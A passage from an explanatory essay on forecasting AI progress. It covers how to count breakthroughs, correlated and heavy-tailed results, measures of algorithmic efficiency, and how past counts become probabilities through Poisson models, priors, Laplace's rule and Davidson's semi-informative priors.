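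Adding more projects doesn't solve the problem if the same cause affects them all:

| Projects | Expected successes | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation with correlation 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.1 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.9 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 31 | 995 |

With independent projects, the relative error falls from 31% to 3%, but with the correlation it stays near 100% however many projects there are. A forecaster would do better to pool projects that depend on different things. If the shared cause changes independently each year, for example, the original thousand projects have an expected total of 100 over ten years, with a standard deviation of 33. If the cause lasts for a decade, as a new method or a long funding boom might, pooling the years helps much less.

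Statisticians call a count overdispersed when it varies more than it would if the events were independent. A simple check is to divide the variance of past yearly counts by their mean. A Poisson process gives a ratio of about 1, and the linked projects above give about 11. Five or ten years of data measure this ratio poorly, though, and it can stay low for a decade because a shared cause hasn't changed yet.

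Links between projects can also make a total steadier. If two teams are racing for the same result and only the first success counts, one team's success rules out the other's. But the total for a field with many such races can still rise or fall when a new tool affects them all.

### When a few results matter most

Progress can be unpredictable even when the number of breakthroughs is perfectly predictable. Suppose a field produces exactly 100 results every year, each with a 99% chance of adding 1 unit of progress and a 1% chance of adding 100. Expected progress is 199 units a year. But the field has a 37% chance of getting no large result and advancing 100 units, a 37% chance of getting one and advancing 199, and a 26% chance of getting two or more and advancing at least 298.

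These are nearly the same odds as for a Poisson count with a mean of 1. The field produces 100 results, but almost all the uncertainty comes from the number of large ones, and on average there is only one. The square-root rule should therefore use the number of results that contribute most of the progress, which may be far smaller than the number that pass the threshold. Statisticians call importance heavy-tailed when rare, very large values make up a substantial part of the total.

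### Which changes made AI training more efficient

The most direct evidence on whether AI progress has this shape comes from attempts to measure how much particular changes contributed to past algorithmic progress. Using data on hundreds of language models, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. This figure is a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which new methods reduce the computation needed for a given performance. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this figure by testing the changes directly.

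The first experiments were ablations, which remove or replace one component to measure how much it contributes. They used a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, with 3.6 million parameters, and measured how much computation each version needed to predict text to a fixed standard. The largest efficiency gain, 1.87 times, came from changing where the network rescales its internal signals. A newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network during training, gave a gain of 1.67 times, and a newer activation function gave 1.17 times. Different learning rate schedules made less than 5% difference.

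The gains also overlapped. All the changes together, including the move from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways to split text into units, and networks that use only some of their parts at a time brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

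Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether some changes become more valuable as training runs grow. They trained LSTMs and Transformers over a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each family's performance as computation increased. The Transformers improved faster, and were 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTMs at an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. But Transformers with and without most of the improvements made since 2017 had nearly parallel curves, so those improvements helped by about the same factor at every size.

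The second change that depends on scale is in how developers divide computation between a larger model and more training data. Developers following a 2020 rule from Kaplan and colleagues would have used too little data in large runs. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the rule in 2022 with what is now called the Chinchilla rule. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of the change from Hoffmann's published formula, without running experiments.

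Gundlach and colleagues estimated that, at the scale of 2023 training runs, the move to Transformers gave a gain of 352 times, the better division of computation 3.7 times, and everything else they included 2.6 times, for a total of about 3,360 times. Because these gains multiply, the researchers compared the gains by their logarithms, which add. On this logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total, and the move to Transformers alone for 72%.

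The two large changes account for 88% of the logarithm of the reconstructed gain, but that gain is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues found. If the larger figure is correct and many small changes make up the difference, the two large changes still account for about 72% of the logarithm.

Extrapolating from small models adds a larger uncertainty. The fitted curves begin at about 10^16 operations, while the 2023 estimate is for 1.3 × 10^22, about a million times as many. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two curves' slopes by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. Anchoring the curves less carefully widened this range to between 17 and 2.16 million times. They also point out that researchers have studied scaling far less for LSTMs than for Transformers, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The two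 changes made up most of the reconstructed progress in all these variations, so the finding that progress was concentrated is more secure than the figure of 3,360.

### Smooth progress from a few discoveries

Estimates of algorithmic progress rise steadily even though two changes made such a difference. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the steadiness may come from spending on computation. The computation used to train notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year. When a method's advantage increases with scale, each larger training run benefits more from it, so the measured gain keeps rising even if nobody discovers anything new.

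They illustrate this with a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same algorithm. Compared with LSTMs, the series shows algorithmic efficiency growing by about 63% a year. But it is always twice as efficient as a simpler kind of Transformer, so that comparison shows no growth, and a forecaster's estimate of progress depends on which comparison they choose.

A smooth trend could come from many small, independent breakthroughs averaging out, or equally well from a few old breakthroughs and a steadily growing input, so it is not good evidence for the first explanation. The two explanations lead to similar forecasts while spending keeps growing, but very different ones if it stalls. Many independent improvements could continue for a while with the same computers, but gains that depend on larger training runs would slow, as Gundlach and colleagues warn, whether the limit came from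 energy, chips or regulation.

The same pattern makes important discoveries harder to recognise. A method that does little for small models may be the next major advance, but researchers won't know until somebody pays to test it on a large one. A forecaster who counts breakthroughs by their initial effect could miss the most important ones.

### One AI agent's research record

A much smaller example shows how a steady rate of success can hide very uneven progress. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had an AI agent improve an unusual image-recognition network in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*. Over about ten weeks, the agent ran roughly a hundred experiments, one at a time, and kept a change only if it improved the network's accuracy.

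On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, accuracy rose from 69.67% to 96.59%. The first change the agent kept, which added a processing step called a feedforward layer, contributed 21.41 of those 26.92 percentage points, or 79.5%. In the last 29 of its first 42 experiments, only six changes succeeded, adding an average of 0.17 points each.

The success rate was a poor guide to progress. In the first phase, 36% of the agent's ideas worked, and in the second, after Safdar and Saadeldin gave it access to research papers, 38% did. A forecast that the rate would stay the same would have been nearly right, but the average gain per success fell from 1.70 points to 0.19.

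This was one run by one agent on one problem, and the starting network lacked a layer that Transformers normally have, so an unusually large gain was available at the start. Measuring progress by accuracy also exaggerates the first change's share, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and later gains had less room. Measured by the logarithm of the error rate, which treats each halving of errors as equal progress, the first change accounts for 56% of the improvement instead of 79.5%.

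## Choosing what to count as a breakthrough

Safdar and Saadeldin's agent kept succeeding at the same rate while its gains shrank, because any change that raised accuracy counted as a success. A count of breakthroughs has the same weakness unless the forecaster sets a minimum size for a breakthrough. The forecaster should also set that minimum before looking at the results, because a rule is easy to adjust afterwards until the count feels right.

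### Writing the rule

The inclusion rule states what kind of result to count. "Advances in AI" is too vague, but "a method for training or running neural networks, first made public during the period" is specific enough for a stranger to apply. The rule also has to settle whether five papers that refine one idea count as one entry or five, and how to date an invention. If inventions are dated by their first description, the transistor dates from 1926, based on Lilienfeld's patent.

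The threshold should be something people can check, such as "at least halves the computation needed to reach a stated score". Every result should have the same amount of time to meet it, perhaps three years from publication.

The forecaster should then choose the period and the sources to search without regard to known breakthroughs. A period that begins with a famous result will always contain at least one breakthrough. Conference proceedings are a better source than histories of the field because they also include methods that had no lasting influence.

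Two people should then classify the candidates independently. Suppose they each accept 5 of 20 candidates and agree on 16 of the 20, or 80%. Two people who each accepted a quarter of the candidates at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75), so the raters have gained 17.5 of the 37.5 percentage points available above chance, or 47%. This figure is Cohen's kappa, and a value this low suggests that the threshold needs clearer wording. Three candidates are accepted by both raters and seven by at least one, so the count is somewhere from 3 to 7.

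The forecaster should report the count under both a looser and a stricter threshold. If the two counts lead to very different forecasts, readers need to know how much the forecast depends on the definition of a breakthrough.

### Expert lists of insights

The most direct way to count breakthroughs is to ask knowledgeable people to list them. The Median Group, a research organisation, did this for AI in 2018. According to *More Insight Timelines*, the group's list of the insights behind current AI goes back to China's Han dynasty.

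The group used the list to forecast when AI would reach human-level generality. According to Epoch AI's review of such forecasts, the model counts discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM, the network design that preceded the Transformer, and fits a straight line to those made since 1945. The user then guesses what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found. Nobody knows this share, and the forecast depends on it as much as on the historical rate. Suppose researchers have found 80 insights and add one a year. If those 80 are 80% of the total, the remaining 20 will take 20 years. If they are only 40%, the remaining 120 will take 120 years.

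According to Epoch AI's summary, the model's estimate was a 4% chance of such AI by 2030 and 15% by 2100. Epoch AI's staff gave it only 3% of the total weight across five models. They also doubted its straight-line trend, because discovery may slow once the easiest insights have been found, or speed up as the number of researchers grows. These forecasts predate GPT-4, and a forecaster today can start from measured capabilities instead. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

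The threshold "at least as significant as the LSTM" is also hard to apply, because two experts could agree on every fact about a method and still disagree about whether it qualifies.

### Jumps above a trend

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) replaces that judgement with a measurement. The research group collected historical data on technologies such as ships, bridges and explosives, and measured how many years ahead of the earlier trend each advance arrived. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, that rise would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the invention arrived 95 years early.

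They counted jumps of at least 10 years and, separately, jumps of at least 100 years. They also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside it.

| Rule | Jumps found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| At least 10 years and robust | 20 | 16 |
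| At least 100 years and robust | 14 | 12 |

The strictest rule gives 14 jumps, less than a sixth of the 88 that the loosest rule gives. The 88 jumps came from 63 events and the 14 from 10, because one event can cause jumps in several measures.

AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these frequencies are at best a loose upper bound for technology in general. The results also depend on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven jumps of 10 to 100 years of progress relative to a linear or exponential trend, but none relative to a hyperbola, which steepens faster than an exponential.

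A threshold in years is also much harder to pass when progress is already fast. AI Impacts found no 10-year jump in the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. It also found none in image recognition in 2012, when AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep learning boom, won the main competition, though it estimated the earlier trend from only two years of competition data.

Reasoning models would fail this test too. When OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, o1-mini scored about 4 points above Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models. That is about eight months of progress at the earlier pace, far short of ten years. But the pace then more than doubled, and by August 2025 GPT-5 was almost 12 points above the old trend, a lead of nearly two years. A forecaster interested in trend-breaking breakthroughs should therefore check for changes in slope as well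 as sudden jumps. AI Impacts recorded some changes in slope separately. For example, after a new class of superconductors appeared in the 1980s, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41.

### Citations, prizes and lists of problems

A forecaster can also rely on other people's recognition of a result. In Epoch AI's *Epoch Database*, an AI model counts as notable if it achieved the best performance on a recognised benchmark, has more than 1,000 citations, or meets another test of use or historical significance. The citation rule is easy to check, but it measures attention, which a dataset or a review article can also attract. It also favours older work and work in large fields.

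Prizes and published lists of open problems have the important advantage of fixing the threshold before the solutions arrive, but they produce very few events. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked in many such records for signs that AI had sped up discovery. The mathematician David Hilbert's list of 1900, which METR split into 28 entries, had only twelve dated solutions by August 2026, the last from 1998. METR judged the list too sparse to show a change in pace.

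Longer lists give better estimates of the rate of breakthroughs. Ben Green, another mathematician, has circulated a list of 100 open problems since 2018, and researchers solved 13 of them from 2019 to 2025, or just under two a year. That is enough for a rough base rate, but only for problems that interested Green.

### Continuous indices

An index avoids the need for a threshold for breakthroughs by adding up progress of every size. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues built one for training efficiency in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected results for about 230 language models and fitted a formula in which prediction error falls as models and training datasets grow, and each parameter and each word of data becomes more effective every year. They estimated that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with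 a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months.

Measuring progress as an equivalent increase in computation works better for a decade of advances than for one discovery. Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer was worth a 9.6-fold increase, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 34.5, but warned that their approach can't reliably measure individual innovations. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate is much higher, at 352-fold, mostly because it lets the Transformer's advantage grow with scale, whereas Ho and colleagues' formula keeps it nearly constant. If a forecaster required a tenfold gain, the Transformer, the most influential AI method of the past decade, would fall just short on the first estimate and easily qualify on the second.

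Ho and colleagues' data also end in 2023 and cover only a model's main training, so they would miss much of what makes reasoning models better.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* offers a broader measure. Individual benchmarks soon become too easy, so the researchers put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

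Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2 and its capability exceeds the difficulty by one unit, it scores 88%. The computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best match all the scores at once. Two models can then be compared even if they were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

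The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Using the same scale, the researchers estimated that better algorithms cut the training computation needed for a given capability by a factor of six each year, but estimates for different families of models ranged from 1 to 50.

They also tested whether the index could be used to detect a trend break. In simulated data with no acceleration, their method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. In the real data, they estimated that progress became 1.95 times as fast from April 2024, just below their threshold of a twofold change. The speedup began five months before the first reasoning models, so the index alone wasn't enough to identify the cause.

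The choice of benchmarks also matters. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information. A single number also doesn't show differences between skills. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than expected from its overall capability. Epoch AI's index uses the same approach with continually updated data. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the group changed the index's statistical model in November 2026 to get better-justified margins of error.

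### A count of AI advances from 2012 to 2025

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how often new AI methods spread widely. The inclusion rule covers methods first published from 2012 to 2025. A method passes the looser threshold if leading systems in at least one of four areas (images, language, games and natural science) adopted it within three years of publication. The stricter threshold requires adoption in at least two areas.

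| Method | First public | Areas within three years | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's large image network, trained on graphics processors | 2012 | Images, games | Yes | Yes |
| Generative adversarial networks, which learn to make images by trying to fool a second network | 2014 | Images | Yes | No |
| Diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step | 2015 | None | No | No |
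| Residual connections, which let signals skip layers | 2015 | Images, games, language | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo's combination of neural networks and search | 2016 | Games | Yes | No |
| The Transformer | 2017 | Language, games | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaFold 2's method for predicting protein structures | 2020 | Science | Yes | No |
| The Chinchilla rule for dividing computation | 2022 | Language | Yes | No |
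| Training models to reason at length | 2024 | Language so far | Yes | Too early |

Eight methods passed the looser threshold in 14 years, a rate of 0.57 a year, or one every 21 months. Only three passed the stricter threshold, a rate of 0.21 a year, or one every four to five years. So requiring one more area cuts the rate by more than half. Redwood Research's estimate of about one massive, trend-breaking breakthrough a decade is lower still because its threshold is higher.

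Some entries are open to dispute. Researchers had trained convolutional networks, the type AlexNet used, since the 1980s, so a second rater might date that advance to well before 2012. The period also starts in the year of AlexNet's success, and starting it in 2013 would make the stricter rate 2 in 13 years, or 0.15. If reasoning models spread to a second area by September 2027, the original rate becomes 4 in 14 years, or 0.29. Reasonable choices therefore change the stricter rate by a factor of nearly two.

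These nine candidates are also famous. A systematic search would probably find more methods that pass, especially under the looser threshold, so the table demonstrates the approach, but its rates are too low to use as base rates.

### Hindsight and late recognition

Diffusion models fail both thresholds, although they later became a leading way to generate images. Researchers described them in 2015, but they didn't produce competitive images until about 2020. A history of AI should include them, but a forecast of how many methods will spread within three years of publication has to leave them out of the past count. A future method that spreads that slowly won't count either.

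The Median Group's list has the opposite problem, because it includes only the insights that current AI turned out to need, and nobody could have compiled it at the time. It leaves out ideas that once looked just as important but belonged to approaches that later lost out. Someone forecasting the number of major insights in the next ten years doesn't yet know which approach will win, so they may count any insight that looks major. The past rate and the forecast would then cover different kinds of insights.

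Recent breakthroughs are undercounted because people haven't had time to recognise them. Suppose that, in the past, 40% of the AI papers that eventually reached 1,000 citations did so within three years. If six papers from three years ago have reached 1,000 so far, the best estimate of the final number is 6 / 0.4 = 15. A forecaster who compared the six with a complete count of 15 from an older year would wrongly infer a sharp decline. The correction is rough, since a count as small as six is uncertain and dividing by 0.4 magnifies the error. It also assumes that citations build up as fast now as they used to. It's often safer to leave out the latest years, or to count only the citations each paper received in its first three years.

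METR's records include clear examples of this delay. Green last revised his list in December 2025. By August 2026, two more problems and half of a third had been solved, and AI had helped with two of these three results, but Green had not yet marked any as solved. The data on software vulnerabilities are harder to interpret. In the first half of 2026, the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities rose by 45% compared with the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose by only 10%. Perhaps the new ones are less serious, or perhaps attackers haven't used them yet, since exploitation can come months or years after disclosure.

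### A falling threshold

The count can also rise faster because people gradually accept smaller results as breakthroughs. Suppose four breakthroughs advance a field by 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a unit. The first takes a year, and the others follow after gaps of six, four and three months.

| Month | Size of step | Total progress | Breakthroughs per year at this pace | Units of progress per year at this pace |
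|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 18 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 22 | 1/4 | 1.75 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 25 | 1/8 | 1.875 | 4 | 0.5 |

Breakthroughs come four times as often by the end, but progress is half as fast as it was at the start. If each breakthrough continues to be half the size of the previous one, total progress will never reach twice the size of the first breakthrough, however often they come.

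Fixing the threshold only partly solves the problem. With a threshold of 1/4, the forecaster counts three breakthroughs that arrive faster and faster, and then no more. The shrinking size of the steps would have been a warning, but a yes-or-no count doesn't record size. The simplest precaution is to record the size of every result that passes the threshold, even if the estimate is crude.

Counting every new record as a breakthrough can easily give small improvements the same weight as large ones. For example, mathematicians have long tried to lower the exponent that describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size. According to METR, the best proven value fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990. Six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024 in total, less than 1% of the earlier fall.

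An increase in the count doesn't always come from smaller results, though. Developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, reported 9 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June. Seven of the 9 were of low severity, compared with 22 of the 36. A stricter count that excludes these rose from 2 to 14, which is faster growth than in the full count. In METR's wider data, the more severe categories also grew, but generally more slowly than the less severe ones.

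### When to use an index instead

An index is usually better when the question is how capable or efficient AI will be, when progress comes from many small improvements, or when raters can't agree on which results qualify. It needs a fixed standard of comparison, such as the one METR describes for the chess program Stockfish. Testers play each new version against the same old version, on the same machine and with the same time limit. The program gained an average of about 50 rating points a year from 2013 to 2026, and nobody had to decide which of the thousands of changes to its code were breakthroughs.

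A count is better than an index when a result has no useful intermediate values, like the proof of a particular theorem, or when progress has no accepted measure. A count also suits a forecaster who needs to know about rare, large results, because an index can take months to show their effect.

Where both a count of individual results and a measure of overall progress are available, forecasters can check one against the other. In a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, METR found five contributions that people credited to AI. That count shows AI producing new results, but the five contributions account for a fairly small share of the roughly 700-fold fall in training time since 2019.

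## Turning a past count into a probability

Dividing the number of past breakthroughs by the length of the period gives an estimate of the event rate μ. A simple formula then converts μ into the probability of at least one breakthrough in the years ahead. However, breakthroughs are so rare that the count is often one or two, or even zero.

### From a rate to a probability

The formula comes from the Poisson process. Divide a period of t years into n equal slices, each so short that it almost never contains two events. Each slice has a chance of about μt/n of containing an event, so the chance that every slice is empty is (1 − μt/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−μt). Therefore

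P(at least one event in t years) = 1 − e^(−μt)

With μ = 0.1 per year, the probability of at least one event is 9.5% over one year, 39% over five years, 63% over ten and 86% over twenty. The five-year probability is lower than the expected number of events, 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, because some five-year periods contain two or more events.

### When the rate is uncertain

The 39% is correct only if μ is exactly 0.1, and a forecaster who has seen one breakthrough in ten years doesn't know that. A rate of 0.1 would produce exactly one event in ten years 37% of the time, compared with 30% for a rate of 0.05 and 27% for a rate of 0.2. The record therefore fits half or double the rate nearly as well.

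The usual solution is to start with a prior, a set of weights given to the possible rates before looking at the record. The forecaster multiplies each rate's weight by the probability that this rate would have produced the record, then uses the new weights to average the forecasts from all the rates.

One common prior for the yearly rate μ is proportional to 1/μ, which gives equal probability to rates between 0.01 and 0.1 and rates between 0.1 and 1. The probability of exactly one event in ten years is 10μ × e^(−10μ), and multiplying this by 1/μ leaves weights proportional to e^(−10μ). At rate μ, the chance of no event in the next five years is e^(−5μ), and its average over these weights is 10/15, or two thirds. The chance of at least one event is therefore 33%.

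The average rate is still 0.1 under these weights, but the probability of at least one event in five years has fallen from 39% to 33%. Raising the rate above the average increases this probability by less than lowering it by the same amount reduces it, because at higher rates more of the events fall in periods that already have one. For example, if μ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, its average is 0.1, but the five-year probability is half of 63%, or 32%.

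The Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/√μ. It comes from a general rule that gives the same forecast whether the forecaster writes the unknown as a rate or as an average waiting time. This prior puts more weight on high rates, which raises the average rate after one event in ten years to 0.15 per year and the five-year probability to 46%.

Both results are cases of one formula. If a forecaster has seen k events in T years, then

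P(at least one event in t years) = 1 − (T / (T + t))^(k + c)

where c is 0 for the 1/μ prior, 1/2 for the Jeffreys prior, and 1 for a flat prior, which gives every rate the same weight.

| Treatment of μ | Five-year forecast after one event in 10 years | Five-year forecast after ten events in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.1 | 39% | 39% |
| Prior proportional to 1/μ | 33% | 39% |
| Jeffreys prior | 46% | 40% |
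| Flat prior | 56% | 42% |

The observed rate is the same in both columns. With ten events the choice of prior hardly affects the forecast, but with one event it changes the forecast by more than 20 percentage points. One event isn't enough to tell which prior is right, so reporting 39% implies more precision than the count supports. It would be more honest to report a range, somewhere between a third and a half.

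That range covers only the averages. Under the Jeffreys prior, there is a 90% chance that μ lies between 0.018 and 0.39, and the five-year probability would be 8% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one. Because μ is so uncertain, new evidence can change the forecast quickly. A second breakthrough next year would raise the five-year forecast from 46% to 61%, while five years without one would lower it to 35%.

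### A breakthrough a decade and "powerful AI" by 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. In November 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the chance of this at about 6%, taking "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year. He made the prediction easier to check by specifying what such systems could do, including virtually all AI research and development without human help.

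Greenblatt relied mainly on trends. METR had found that the length of the software tasks AI systems complete half of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human engineers, was growing exponentially. If this trend continued, the length would reach about 16 hours by the end of 2026, or about 3 hours at an 80% success rate. He guessed that the lengths would be about half that for ordinary engineering work inside AI companies. He estimated that getting powerful AI by March 2027 would require AI systems to succeed at most tasks lasting many months by September 2026 and to automate research engineering fully by December, which would take far faster progress than the trend.

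Greenblatt used the base rate to answer the objection that a massive algorithmic breakthrough might lift progress far above the trend. He put the rate at about one such breakthrough a decade, and added that the trend already includes some substantial advances. Smaller breakthroughs helped produce the past growth, so adding them to a forecast based on that growth would count them twice.

The formula shows how much this reply matters. About 18 months remained from early November 2025 to the end of April 2027. With μ = 0.1 a year, the chance of at least one trend-breaking breakthrough in that period is 1 − e^(−0.15), or 14%. With one every two years, it would be 53%. Greenblatt thought that powerful AI this soon would probably require such a breakthrough. If one were certainly required, his 6% forecast would mean that a breakthrough had a 43% chance of being large enough and early enough. With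 the same 43%, the higher rate would give a 23% chance of powerful AI by the end of the period.

Greenblatt did not publish this calculation, and he left some room for other routes to powerful AI. But it shows that the trends and the base rate supported different conclusions. The trends made powerful AI by early 2027 unlikely unless something unusual happened, and the base rate limited the chance of one such event, a breakthrough. On its own, a rate of one breakthrough a decade is not evidence of how far AI systems were from automating research in 2025.

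The rate was also a judgement, made without a published list of past breakthroughs. Treating it as one event in ten observed years gives an 18-month probability of 13% with the 1/μ prior and 19% with the Jeffreys prior. These two probabilities are closer together than the five-year ones, and his argument holds with either.

In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%, because he had seen much faster progress on large software tasks whose results are easy to check. A forecaster who relied only on the base rate would have had little reason to update, since five more months of history could hardly have changed an estimate of one breakthrough per decade.

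### Events that have never happened

If the past count is zero, the forecast depends on the method, so the forecaster needs some way to choose one. Dividing the count by the length of the period gives a rate of zero and a forecast of 0%, as does the 1/μ prior. After ten years without an event, the Jeffreys prior gives an 18% chance of at least one in the next five years, and the flat prior gives 33%.

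The oldest answer comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p. As Understanding Uncertainty's *Laplace's law of succession* explains, if every value of p seemed equally likely at the start, then after r successes in n trials a good estimate of p is

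(r + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession adds two imaginary trials to the record, one success and one failure. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is therefore 1/(n + 2).

Forecasters have applied this rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as people can. AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 yearly trials, all failures. The rule gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in 2021. The chance of 16 more failures, through the end of 2036, is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81. The chance of AGI by then is therefore about 20%.

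The same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. These numbers also depend on the unit of time, which had no effect on the researchers' actual prospects. With two-year trials, the chance of success within ten years is 83%, and with monthly trials it is 99%.

*Survival Times and Probabilities* attributes the problem to the fact that the rule doesn't account for continuous time, and recommends assuming a constant chance per unit of time instead, as in the Poisson process. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) also propose a correction in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. If no events occurred in the past T years, it gives a probability of t / (T + t) for the next t years, the same as the flat prior on μ. After 64 years without AGI, the chance of AGI in the next 16 years is 16/80, or 20%.

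This is almost exactly what the yearly version of Laplace's rule gave, and monthly trials also give 20%. The blog Entropic Thoughts points out that the ordinary rule comes close to the continuous answer whenever the trials are short compared with the forecast period. So the unit of time matters much less after a long record than at the start of one. But the correction doesn't make the early forecasts sensible, because t / (T + t) approaches 100% as T approaches zero. By this formula, someone who had just begun a project would be almost certain to finish it within any period.

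The rule can also mislead when the past count is small but not zero. The RAND Forecasting Initiative gives forecasters a spreadsheet formula that treats each past day as a trial, adds one event to the count, and applies the resulting daily chance to the remaining days. For one event in ten years, this nearly doubles the rate, to 0.2 a year, and gives a five-year forecast of 63%. That is higher than any figure in the table above, because the formula adds an event and then treats the new rate as exact. With ten events in a century, the extra event would make little difference, and the forecast would be 42%.

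### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Laplace's rule goes wrong at the start because it assumes that the forecaster knows nothing at all. Someone who applied it to a month-old building would expect the building to stand for about another month, although everyone knows that buildings usually last for decades. This is an example from Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Davidson kept Laplace's idea of repeated trials, but let the forecaster set four inputs:

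- The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes controls how fast failures lower the forecast. With more of them, the forecaster is surer of the first-trial probability and changes it less.
- The start-time is the date from which failures count as evidence.
- The trial definition says what one trial is, such as a calendar year or a fixed percentage increase in research effort.

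If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (N + n/v)

Davidson's central estimate for yearly trials was a first-trial probability of 1/300, with one virtual success and a start in 1956. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1 / (300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance of 16 more failures is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which is 363/379, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%.

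In this calculation, 64 years of failure reduce the yearly chance of success only from 1/300 to 1/364. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means an even chance of success within the first 299 years. A forecaster who expected AGI to be hard from the beginning therefore shouldn't be surprised that it hasn't arrived. Davidson concluded that very low forecasts for 2036 come mainly from a low first-trial probability, and only slightly from the record of failure.

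The number of virtual successes matters more when the first-trial probability is high. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives the example of a first-trial probability of 1/100 followed by 100 failures. With one virtual success, the chance falls to 1/200, but with ten it falls only to 1/110. Davidson preferred to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes. At his central estimate of the first-trial probability, choosing 0.5 instead of 1 would lower the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

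If every year counts equally, the forecast can depend heavily on the start-time. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, starting in 1956 gives a 9% chance of AGI by 2036, starting in 2000 gives 12%, and starting in 5000 BC gives only 0.2%. But nobody was seriously trying to build AGI in the Bronze Age. When Davidson weighted each year by the amount of technological progress in it, the seven millennia before 1956 counted as only 139 modern years, and the forecast for the 5000 BC start rose to 5%.

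### Choosing the reference class

The first-trial probability matters most, and it has to come from a reference class. Davidson used four classes and gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out fields that failed, he made both an optimistic estimate of 1/50 and a cautious one of 1/300 for this class. These give forecasts for 2036 of 12% and 4%, so a forecaster who has chosen a class can still be uncertain by a factor of three.

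A second class contained technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson found only two good candidates, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. He assumed that such events are more likely in years with more technological progress, which gave a chance of between 1/40 and 1/130 for a modern year, much higher than two events in 10,000 years would suggest. Since AGI is only one of the developments that might transform society, he treated these figures as upper limits.

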